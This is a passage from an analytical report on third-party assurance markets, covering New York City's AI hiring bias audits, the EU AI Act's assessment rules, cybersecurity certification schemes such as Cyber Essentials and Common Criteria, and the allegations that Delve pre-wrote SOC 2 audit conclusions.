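Missing data caused a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

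*s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)*

For example, suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of the white applicants. The reported ratio is 1.0. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, and the ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33.

If everyone with missing data belonged to a single group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%, which is still far too high for a clean report to be reassuring.

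Some vendors did not explain such limits carefully. One auditor gave tools a "pass" although most of the applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers never found a published audit in which it had failed a tool. The law allows auditors to be more rigorous. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law lets them decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But an employer that wants only to comply has no reason to pay for the extra work.

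### A regulator that found one problem in 32

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years under the law and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

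The Comptroller's staff also repeated some of the department's work. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so it could probably have done much better without any new science.

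Weak enforcement limits what employers will pay for an audit. Suppose an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of getting the maximum fine. Its expected loss is about $5,500 a year, so if it cares only about the fine, it will not pay more than that for an audit. If a careful audit costs $30,000 and a quick one $4,000, it will buy the quick one. A $10,000 voucher would not change that, because the careful audit would still cost $20,000 and the quick one would be free. Raising the chance of a fine to 10% would make the careful audit affordable, but the employer would choose it only if the quick one no longer satisfied the regulator.

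The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. If it follows through, auditors may face questions about their methods for the first time. DLA Piper, which sells legal advice on such matters, suggests that employers have lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which would help keep any problems confidential. The first effect of stricter enforcement could therefore be more private reviews. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

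### Where the EU AI Act requires an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act covers far more companies than the New York law, but it requires less independent assessment than its reputation suggests. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements in areas such as data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43 determines who does the assessment. In some cases it must be a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to do assessments under EU product law.

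| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Original start | Start under the May 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The developer | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it fully applies official European standards; otherwise a notified body | August 2026 | December 2027 |
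| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the existing product law | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The developer of a hiring tool can therefore assess its own product. It can hire an outside firm to help, buy software that organises the evidence and writes the documents, or do everything itself. The Act gives vendors such as Deeploy and Giskard many possible customers without requiring those customers to seek an independent opinion.

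The dates changed because the official standards were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the dates in the last column. On that timetable, a vendor that had expected a rush of customers before August 2026 has to wait another 16 months for the deadline.

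Vendors don't lose all their income during the delay. They told the DRCF in 2024 that they were already prioritising the Act, two years before its main duties were due to begin, and large companies may want to prepare early or ask their suppliers to. But a client that buys only to meet a deadline can put off the purchase. A startup that spends €150,000 a month more than it earns would need €2.4 million to survive a 16-month delay, almost as much as Deeploy's entire grant. It could easily end up using public money meant to improve its product to stay open instead.

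Notified bodies could also lose customers if a delay gives standards writers time to finish the standards for biometric systems. Until those standards are ready, developers of biometric systems must get an outside assessment. Afterwards, developers that follow the standards in full can assess themselves. Biometric developers are the only large group of software developers that the Act would otherwise have required to use an independent assessor.

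## What cybersecurity certification markets teach

Companies have been buying cybersecurity certificates for more than 20 years, long enough to ask whether certified organisations and products turned out safer than others. Few researchers have checked, and their findings differ.

| Scheme | What the assessor relies on | Did the certified turn out safer? |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe privacy seal | Mostly the website's own statements | No, certified sites were twice as likely to be untrustworthy |
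| BBBOnLine privacy seal | A more detailed review of the website | Slightly, though this may be chance |
| Cyber Essentials (UK) | Answers about five technical controls, or tests of them | Certified firms made 80% to 92% fewer insurance claims, but may have been safer anyway |
| Common Criteria | Laboratory tests of one version of a product | Unknown |
| FedRAMP and CMMC (US) | Tests and documents from government suppliers | Unknown |

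### The websites that wanted a privacy seal

In the 2000s, a website's owner could pay TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for a seal to show visitors that the site handled their data properly. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. BBBOnLine, which belonged to the American business association BBB, sold a rival seal. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

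Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared about half a million popular websites with and without trust seals. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a security company that Edelman advised. Its software entered a unique email address in each web form and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded the programs that websites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware. TRUSTe had certified 924 of the sites, and 50 of these (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without its seal.

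Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when an offer mainly attracts the people it suits least. A well-known, honest shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site that makes its money from spyware gains more because it has more suspicion to overcome. Such sites fail or don't apply if the certifier checks carefully, but they apply and pass if it mostly takes their word.

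A seal should reassure visitors only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

TRUSTe (2006) had rejected an earlier version of these findings, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. That may be true, but TRUSTe's rules did not restrict spyware or the number of emails a site could send, so a site could follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. TRUSTe's handling of complaints is harder to defend, because it concluded that none of the 3,416 it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

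TRUSTe's membership also got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 1.8% were in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures are approximate because Edelman judged past members by their later behaviour. One explanation is that visitors learn slowly, so the good reputation of a certifier's first clients helps it sell seals to worse ones.

BBBOnLine did better, with only three untrustworthy sites among 287, or about 1%. With so few sites, the difference could be chance. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the seal was associated with lower estimated trustworthiness, though the result was not statistically significant. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine reported only 631 privacy certificates in total, built up a backlog, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

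A government that paid a fixed sum for every privacy seal would have given most of the money to TRUSTe. Paying for more BBBOnLine evaluators might have shortened its queue without lowering its standard, but officials would first have had to know which certifier was more careful. Edelman could determine this only because SiteAdvisor had tested the websites independently.

### Five controls against common attacks

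The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, certifies that an organisation has five technical controls in place. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, explains in *Cyber Essentials* (2025) how officials chose them. GCHQ staff had investigated attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but had used ordinary techniques, and at least one of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing.

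The five controls are firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. They are meant to stop attackers who use publicly known tools over the internet. Industry groups suggested many more controls, but officials kept to five because none of the others helped enough against these attackers to justify the extra cost and difficulty.

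For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and a licensed certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

There is good evidence that the Cyber Essentials controls themselves work. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, summarises two studies by Such and colleagues. In the first, from 2015, the controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet, and without the controls none were mitigated. The 99% seems to include partial mitigation, because *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) reports that the controls completely mitigated 131, or about two-thirds. The second,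 from 2019, found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls fully mitigated 69%, partly mitigated 29% and failed to mitigate 1.5%.

The 2024 study then examined 45 reports of real attacks from a company that manages security for others. It found that the controls would have stopped most of the attacks early, including the ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

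These studies test whether security controls work. They don't show whether certified firms are safer, because a certified firm may have switched off a control such as its firewall. Researchers would need data on what happened to certified firms to find that out.

### How much of the insurance gap is selection?

In October 2024 Clark, the UK's cybersecurity minister, said that the government could now prove the Cyber Essentials scheme worked. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark cited insurance data showing that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim. Pye Tait's evaluation, which the government published the same day, put the figure at 80%, based on claims made in 2022. For every 100 claims by uncertified organisations, an equal number of certified organisations would make eight claims by Clark's figure and 20 by Pye Tait's.

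Anne W (2024), who heads industry assurance at NCSC, attributes the 92% figure to the provider of the free insurance that many organisations get with their certificate. The 80% figure comes from comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. Differences in cover therefore can't explain it, but firms that choose to get certified may have been more careful from the start.

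Certified firms could make far fewer insurance claims than other firms even if certification had no effect. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms have a 10% chance, whether or not they are certified. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of the others are, 1.45% of certified firms would make a claim each year, compared with 7.3% of the others. The certified firms' rate would be 80% lower only because more of them are careful.

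The 92% gap is harder to explain by selection alone. With the same claim rates, careless firms are ten times as likely to claim as careful ones, so the gap would be only 90% even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless. Selection alone could produce a 92% gap only if careless firms were more than 12 times as likely to claim.

Certified organisations describe themselves as careful. Pye Tait asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how fully they would have adopted each control without certification, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. Pye Tait warns that some may have been overconfident, and in interviews several described weaknesses they had found only because of certification.

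However, many organisations got certified for reasons other than caution. The most common main reason, given by 35%, was that government contracts required it. A careless firm that wants such a contract has to apply for certification too.

Selection can also make a certificate look less effective than it is. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows medium-sized and large businesses and large charities over time. Those that had suffered a damaging incident were more likely to improve their use of the five controls afterwards. However, 57% of them reported another damaging incident at their next interview, compared with 16% of organisations that had previously reported none. If recent victims seek certification, certified organisations will include some unusually frequent targets.

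Evidence from St James's Place, a wealth management company, is less affected by self-selection. The company asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, so careful businesses were not the only ones to join. Its head of cybersecurity reported a fall of about 80% in security incidents. But there was no comparison group, and the company may have improved its security in other ways at the same time.

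Cyber Essentials probably prevents attacks, because the controls work and certification gives firms a reason to adopt them, but how many is unknown. The insurer could produce a much better estimate by comparing each firm's claims before and after certification with those of similar firms that got certified later.

### A growing industry that hardly anyone fails

Cyber Essentials has achieved much of what governments hope for in AI assurance. By 2025, 380 certification bodies employed 927 assessors, and 85% of the bodies were small firms. Monthly certificates rose from 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024. The government created this market mainly by requiring certificates for some of its own contracts. Pye Tait describes the government's cost of running the scheme as minimal.

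The industry is still small compared with the economy. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* pointed out that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations were certified after ten years. But most British businesses have no employees and may have little to protect. CyberSmart, a cybersecurity vendor, estimates that the 46,245 certificates issued in the year to June 2026 would cover about 3.3% of businesses with employees.

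Only 1.1% of applicants fail, and by 2025 the failure rate had fallen for four years in a row. Certification bodies may be lenient because applicants choose and pay them, or applicants may fix their problems before the assessor decides. Ten of the 33 users Pye Tait interviewed said their certification body regularly gave them useful advice. That advice may well make users safer, but it also makes the assessor partly responsible for the work it judges.

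A certifier's failure rate does not show whether it is rigorous. TRUSTe turned away 12% of applicants, about 11 times the failure rate of Cyber Essentials, but the websites it certified were still worse as a group than the average website. A funder who measured rigor by rejection rates would have preferred TRUSTe to Cyber Essentials.

The short, concrete list of controls in Cyber Essentials is a better reason for confidence. Broader certificates can miss basic protections. Among 53 organisations in Pye Tait's survey that had ISO 27001, the main international certificate for managing information security, but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls.

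Companies that rely on a supplier's certificate also seem to value an outside test. Those that check their suppliers' security estimated that a basic certificate cut the time spent on these checks by 22%, and Cyber Essentials Plus by 32%. Some interviewees did not trust the basic certificate because suppliers assess themselves. These companies could lose data if a supplier is careless, so they have reason to care how it earned its certificate. But only 8% of those asked had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

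### Free certificates for small organisations

The UK has also subsidised the organisations that need certificates. In 2015 it offered small firms vouchers of up to £5,000 for specialist cybersecurity advice. More recently, the Funded Cyber Essentials Programme has given small organisations in vulnerable sectors, such as charities and legal firms, free certification and practical help. IASME, which runs Cyber Essentials for the government, reports in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* that 311 organisations received this support that year. By 2025 the total had reached 554.

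The funded programme pays for help with installing security controls and for Cyber Essentials Plus, which requires an assessor to test the organisation's systems. A small charity that would otherwise have bought the cheapest certificate, or none, therefore gets help improving its security and an independent check. If the programme had offered a voucher for either level of certificate, the charity might have spent it on the lower one, which requires only a questionnaire.

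No published evaluation appears to compare the funded organisations with similar ones that received no funding. Pye Tait's evaluation covers Cyber Essentials as a whole and does not isolate the effect of free places. The number of organisations helped is evidence that the programme delivered its service, but not that those organisations suffered fewer attacks.

The programme was large enough to test whether its free help reduced damaging incidents. Suppose 16% of small organisations suffer such an incident each year, and the help halves this to 8%. If the government had awarded places by lottery, a comparison of about 255 winners with 255 losers would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The losers could have received the help a year later. A future subsidy for AI assurance could use the same design if someone could count the harm it was meant to prevent.

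### When the manufacturer chooses the laboratory

Cyber Essentials certifies organisations, while the Common Criteria, an international standard, is the main basis for certifying the security of products such as firewalls, routers and smart cards. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) draws on experience as an evaluator at an accredited US laboratory to explain how the process works and where it goes wrong.

The manufacturer writes a Security Target, a document that states which parts of the product it wants evaluated and what security it claims for them. It then hires a licensed laboratory, whose staff set up the product following the manufacturer's instructions, test the claims and write a report. A national authority reviews the report and issues the certificate, which more than 30 countries recognise. The process usually takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

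Governments once did security evaluations themselves. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces the certification system back to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense, which recommended that experts acting for the responsible agency test computers that held classified information. The National Security Agency later evaluated products on this basis. Under the Common Criteria, manufacturers instead choose and pay commercial laboratories, so they have a reason to pick one that asks fewer questions or works faster.

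The national authority's review is supposed to prevent this, and a careless laboratory can lose its licence. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence for carelessness. Laboratories with high standards complained to them of losing business because of those standards, as economic theory predicts when clients mainly want a certificate.

The Ingenico i3300, a terminal that shops used to read bank cards and PINs, shows what can go wrong when no government authority reviews a laboratory's evaluation. Its maker advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, which required it to resist attempts to tap the PIN. Murdoch and colleagues found that a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried the unencrypted PIN. They later learned that a licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government authority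 had reviewed the work.

The UK banking industry's trade body called such devices "evaluated" instead of "certified", and few shopkeepers would notice the difference. Murdoch and colleagues could not find out which laboratory had done the work, so nobody could hold it to account. They also describe banks that cited certification in fraud disputes with customers but withheld the reports, so the customers could not challenge the work of a laboratory they had not chosen.

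### What a certificate leaves out

An honest laboratory can also certify a product with a serious flaw if the flaw is outside the agreed scope. The IBM 4758, a device that protected banks' encryption keys, had passed the highest level of FIPS 140, a related US standard. It had wire mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors to prevent tampering. But the evaluation did not cover the IBM software that controlled how people could use the keys.

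This software failed to check that the two weaker halves of each strong key belonged together. An attacker could have the device create two weak keys, work out each by trying every possibility, and join them into what looked like one strong key. The device would then use this key to encrypt its other keys, and the attacker could decrypt them all. In 2001, finding the weak keys took about two days. The X-ray detectors did not help because the attacker never had to open the box.

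Patel explains why manufacturers choose the wrong scope for certification. Marketing staff may want to certify as much as possible, while a consultant may look for the smallest claim that will earn a certificate. A manufacturer can also declare that another system handles passwords, in which case the laboratory assumes that this important security function works and does not test it. Buyers rarely check these limits on what was certified.

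The US authority now relies on a shared list of requirements for each type of product, and a manufacturer has to meet its list exactly. This prevents one firewall maker from choosing easier tests than another.

A well-defined test can be demanding. If a manufacturer claims that its router supports 12 encryption options, the evaluator tries each one while watching the network traffic, and may find that only nine work. The evaluator can also present a forged or broken security certificate to see whether the router rejects it. These checks require little judgement, so a manufacturer would find it hard to persuade the evaluator to pass a product that fails them.

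The certificate covers one version of the product with one set of settings. If the manufacturer releases an update, or a customer switches on a feature that was off during the tests, the certificate no longer applies. Customers may then have to choose between the certified version and one with the latest security fixes.

### Twenty years without an answer

Critics have long asked whether Common Criteria certificates make products safer. FCW's *GAO* (2006) reported that the US federal auditor, the Government Accountability Office, had criticised the US authority for offering no metrics or evidence that certification made products safer. Evaluations took so long that sometimes only older versions of a product were certified. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) quoted Symantec's director of product certification as saying, "We're just going through the motions."

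According to eWeek, a task force of US officials and industry executives had proposed that the government pay part of the cost of certification, which could run to millions of dollars. The subsidy might have helped small manufacturers that could not afford an evaluation. But it would have spent public money on a process whose benefits nobody had measured, and manufacturers would still have chosen their own laboratories.

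Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, built software that read the public documents for 5,356 current and past certificates and matched the products with a US database of known vulnerabilities. They found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This suggests that a certificate's requirements affect product security, although manufacturers that accept stricter requirements may already be better at security.

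Some products with high levels of certification still had critical flaws, including ones that let attackers recover secret keys. Even a rigorous evaluation misses some faults, so these flaws alone do not show that the scheme is ineffective. To judge its value, researchers would need to compare certified products with similar uncertified ones and account for popularity, since people look harder for flaws in widely used products.

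### Assessors for the US government's suppliers

Two US programmes use private assessors to check companies that handle government data. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011, covers cloud services. A cloud company usually hires an accredited assessor to test its security, and a government agency uses the results to decide whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can then reuse the assessment.

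Under FedRAMP, the company pays the assessor, but the agency that relies on the report decides whether to authorise the system and has its own data at risk. The assessor may also work as a consultant, though not for a company it is assessing. Companies must keep scanning their systems for vulnerabilities after authorisation, so FedRAMP handles change better than a certificate for a single version does.

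Official audits of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, have focused more on whether agencies use it and what it costs than on how many faults assessors miss. In 2019 the GAO found that 15 of 24 agencies did not always use FedRAMP when they authorised cloud services. Companies complained that authorisation was slow and expensive. In March 2025 the government announced FedRAMP 20x, a reform that replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks. These checks can run far more often than a yearly review, but someone still has to test whether they work.

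Defence contractors could previously declare for themselves that they protected sensitive information, but in 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires many of them to get a certificate from a private assessor that they choose and pay.

CMMC has stronger rules on conflicts of interest than most such schemes. Nobody may take part in assessing a company that they helped prepare for CMMC within the previous three years. Government staff also inspect the assessment firms' security. Even so, in January 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the department had not effectively implemented its process for authorising these firms, which risked approving unqualified ones.

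There is also a shortage of assessors. The department estimated that about 77,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment. When the requirement began to appear in contracts in November 2025, there were roughly 100 authorised assessment firms. To assess every company once, each firm would have to complete about 770 assessments, or more than 250 a year for three years. Subsidised training could ease the shortage, but a contractor that needs a certificate to keep its business will be tempted by whichever assessor promises the quickest result, and a government in a hurry may be tempted to authorise assessors before checking them properly.

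### Europe's certificates and its small manufacturers

The EU has built its own certification scheme, EUCC, on the Common Criteria. It began operating in February 2025 and is voluntary in most cases. Accredited private laboratories still do the testing. The main improvement is that manufacturers must monitor their products for new vulnerabilities after certification and deal with them. If they do not, an authority can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

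The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, reaches many more companies. It sets security requirements for most products that connect to a device or network, and its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. As under the AI Act, most manufacturers can assess their own products. Only some of the more sensitive types, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor.

The Cyber Resilience Act also makes allowances for small firms. They can use simplified technical documents, assessors must take their size into account when setting fees, and member states are to offer them guidance, training and, where appropriate, help with testing. The EU funds SECURE, a project that gives small firms grants towards the cost of complying.

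A small manufacturer could spend such a grant on finding and fixing weaknesses in its product, or on a consultant who writes the required documents. Both help it comply, but only the first makes the product harder to attack. It is too early to know which kind of spending will dominate. The EU could find out by buying some funded products and similar unfunded ones, and paying experts to attack them.

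### What would change for AI

AI assurance schemes could choose their requirements the way British officials chose the Cyber Essentials controls. The officials started from real attacks, asked what would have stopped them and left out measures that added little. Someone designing a certificate for hiring tools could begin with known cases of discrimination. If many resulted from cut-off scores that nobody had tested for each job, the certificate could require that test instead of a long policy on ethical principles.

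The US approach to product evaluation could also help. A shared list of requirements for each type of AI system would stop developers from choosing the easiest scope. For a hiring tool, the list could specify which groups to compare, what data to use and how to treat missing records. It would be harder to agree on a list for a general chatbot, since experts may differ on which answers count as failures.

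AI systems also change too often for the Common Criteria model. If an evaluation takes a year and the developer updates the system every two months, the certificate will be about six versions out of date when issued. Cyber Essentials avoids part of this problem by certifying habits, such as installing security updates promptly, which remain useful as software changes. A comparable rule for AI could require developers to repeat a set of tests before every release and hold back any version that fails. But this rule would only be as good as the tests, whereas a security update usually fixes a known flaw.

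Outcomes would also be harder to measure. A firm locked out of its files by ransomware knows that something is wrong and may call its insurer. An applicant rejected by a biased tool usually gets the same message as every other rejected applicant, so the tool could discriminate for years without an insurer seeing a claim. A fall in claims after certification would therefore be little evidence that such faults had become rarer, and researchers would have to test the systems themselves, as SiteAdvisor did with websites.

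## The Delve case: automated compliance without public subsidy

American software companies usually prove their security to customers with a SOC 2 report, which comes from a private accounting firm rather than a government-run scheme such as Cyber Essentials. In March 2026, anonymous authors accused Delve, a US startup that promised to make companies compliant in days, of writing auditors' conclusions before any audit. Delve denies this. Its known funding came from private investors. If the allegations are true, private money and eager customers can produce fast compliance without public subsidy, but the case can't show that subsidy makes assessors careless.

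### How a SOC 2 report is made

A SOC 2 report describes how a company protects its customers' data and gives an accountant's opinion on whether the protections work. Companies buy one voluntarily, often because a large customer wants to see it before signing a contract. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. A company that passes an ISO 27001 audit, by contrast, receives a certificate.

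The company writes a description of its systems, signs a statement that the description is accurate, and lists its security measures, known as controls. The auditor then decides how to test each control, records the results and writes an overall opinion. Only an independent, US-licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign that opinion. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, such as three months.

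Suppose one control requires all staff laptops to be encrypted. An auditor might pick 25 laptops at random and check each one. If one laptop in ten is unencrypted, the auditor has about a 93% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor instead accepts a ready-made statement that the control works, the chance is zero, but the report may look the same.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which sets the standards for these reports, requires auditors to be independent in fact and appearance. An auditor can't run a client's security and then judge it, and must reach its own conclusions.

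Compliance software gives the client draft policies, gathers evidence such as screenshots and system settings, and passes that evidence to the auditor. This doesn't have to make an audit worse. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, published the month before the Delve allegations, accountants said such tools made their work more efficient but worried that vendors who advertise speed put pressure on audit firms.

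A software vendor may also introduce its customers to an auditor, which changes the auditor's incentives. If each client pays $1,000 a year, an auditor who loses one over an unwelcome report loses only that fee, but would lose $300,000 a year if a vendor that supplied 300 clients moved them to a more lenient auditor. AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) warns that accountants increasingly enter business arrangements with these vendors that can seriously threaten compliance with its code of conduct.

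### What the anonymous authors allege

Delve started in 2023 and raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million. That December, someone anonymously emailed a few hundred clients to say that anyone could open a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports. People at several client companies began to compare notes, and in March the pseudonymous DeepDelver (2026) published their findings and the leaked files in *Delve*.

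The files included 494 SOC 2 reports. One stock sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, and a sentence with the same grammatical mistake appeared in 492. Some later accounts described 493 near-identical reports, but a shared sentence doesn't prove that. DeepDelver does claim that nearly all the text came from a master template, and that clients typically added only a signature, a few paragraphs about the company, a network diagram and an organisation chart.

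Shared descriptions might be fairly harmless, since many startups run similar software on the same few cloud services. The allegation about auditors' conclusions is more serious. According to DeepDelver, some drafts contained the tests, the results and the auditor's final opinion before the client had described its systems. One client, part of a listed company, replaced the standard description with its own detailed one. Its report still had the same tests and conclusions as the others, and these tests and conclusions did not cover many of the measures the client had described.

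All 259 Type II drafts also listed the same four controls as impossible to test. Supposedly, no client had a security incident, changed key staff or lost a customer during the audit period. If each company had a 10% chance of losing a customer, the probability that none of the 259 did would be about one in 700 billion. Even with a 1% chance each, it would be about 7%.

The remaining control was cybersecurity insurance. According to the drafts, the auditor could not test this because there had been no incidents, but an auditor can test it by asking to see the policy. A careful reader could have spotted that mistake in a single report.

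These were drafts, however, so an auditor could in principle have done the tests later and rewritten the results. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports and found that the auditor had only added a digital signature. DeepDelver says this was true of every company in the spreadsheet but gives only two examples. An independent comparison of all the final reports would do much to settle the matter.

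DeepDelver also alleges that the software offered clients ready-made evidence they could accept with a click, including minutes of board meetings that had never happened, a standard set of ten risks and three invented security incidents. One of the companies behind the post says that Delve marked checks as passed for employees who had not done them, and approved the company's handling of health data even though a few laptops were unencrypted.

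The same client says Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2 and came down to $13,000, repeating that it would lose money if it went any lower. When the client mentioned a competitor, it says, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which experts try to break into a client's systems. Even if everything else had been free, $6,000 would have paid the testers only $30 an hour. The client says it received an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

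A low price is weak evidence by itself, because startups often sell at a loss to win customers. But DeepDelver also reports getting a quote of less than $2,000 for both audits from a director of one of the audit firms Delve used. As with the cheap environmental audits in Gujarat, it is hard to see how that would pay for careful testing.

### Delve's reply and what others confirmed

Delve's chief executive told clients in December that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but that their audits remained valid. On 20 March, the company answered the post at more length. *The Delve Scandal*, by Sherry, reports that Delve argued similar reports are to be expected because most modern compliance software gives clients a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards. Delve called its templates "starting points only" and said that customers were responsible for reviewing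 and finalising their own materials.

That is a reasonable explanation for similar policies and lists of controls. It does not explain why different companies would have identical test results, which are supposed to come from an auditor who has examined each company.

| Allegation | Delve's reply | What others have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet with links to draft reports was open to the public | True, because of human error | Delve's own admission settles this, but it did not say whether outsiders could open the reports themselves |
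| Delve wrote auditors' conclusions in advance | Templates are only a start, and independent auditors issue the final opinions | No named outsider has confirmed it |
| Clients could adopt invented evidence | Customers must review and finalise their own materials | One client found gaps between its policies and its practice |
| Audit firms signed without checking | The firms are independent and accredited, and other vendors use them too | No official finding is public |

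The client in the third row is Wispr Flow, which began an internal audit after the post appeared. Its chief technology officer said the company was already closing the gaps and had hired one of Delve's rivals. This supports the complaint that a client could pass without doing everything its policies promised, but it does not show that anyone invented evidence.

The accusers warrant caution because they are anonymous, and Sherry notes speculation that the author had links to a competitor. In a 3 April video quoted in The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

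However, a competitor could also publish genuine documents, and how the authors got the files doesn't change what the files contain. The authors also admit that one of their companies knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them, and that it kept quiet when the software gave its customers false answers about its security. People inventing a story to damage a rival would have little reason to include these admissions.

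### What happened to the company

Several clients distanced themselves from Delve. Sherry reports that Bland, which makes AI agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor to review its controls. The sales software company 11x said it would change vendors, and the coding platform Lovable said it had already left in late 2025. WeMoral, a firm that sells whistleblowing software, says in its post *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* that Delve offered new audits for free. Results from those audits would be valuable evidence, but none appear to be public.

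Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory in early April. The removal may have had little to do with audits. In a second post, also titled *Delve*, DeepDelver had accused the company of selling a customer's open-source software as its own, in breach of the licence. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by Captain Compliance, another vendor, quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's head reportedly said that founders in its community must be able to trust one another. Insight Partners, which led the $32 million investment, briefly took down its article about the deal, according to WeMoral.

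The evidence that Delve has been sued is thin. WeMoral writes that a class action filed in a federal court in California on 21 April names Delve. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes a suit the law firm filed in the same court that day, on behalf of people whose data may have leaked from Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, which is open-source software. WeMoral and Hausfeld may be describing the same case, but Hausfeld's description is about Mercor, so it is uncertain whether Delve is a defendant. ComplianceHub describes an earlier suit over the breach that targets Mercor alone.

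No court ruling on the allegations or government investigation of Delve appears to be public. Delve's clients may face their own legal problems, since a company that told customers it was secure remains responsible for that statement. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them.

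### What investors and buyers could see

Delve said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries. It was a success by the measures that governments usually apply to startups, such as private investment and sales, and a public fund that judged assurance firms by those measures could easily have chosen it. Private investors risked their own money on Delve, so requiring subsidised firms to attract private investment too would not necessarily protect a government from the same mistake.

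Venture capital can also work like a supply-side subsidy by letting a startup sell below cost for years, which puts pressure on competitors that do more checking. If a firm lost $5,000 on every customer, $32 million would cover its losses on 6,400 customers. It is unknown whether Delve sold at a loss, but such competition could affect careful assurance firms with or without government involvement. This could be an argument for subsidising careful firms, if officials could identify them.

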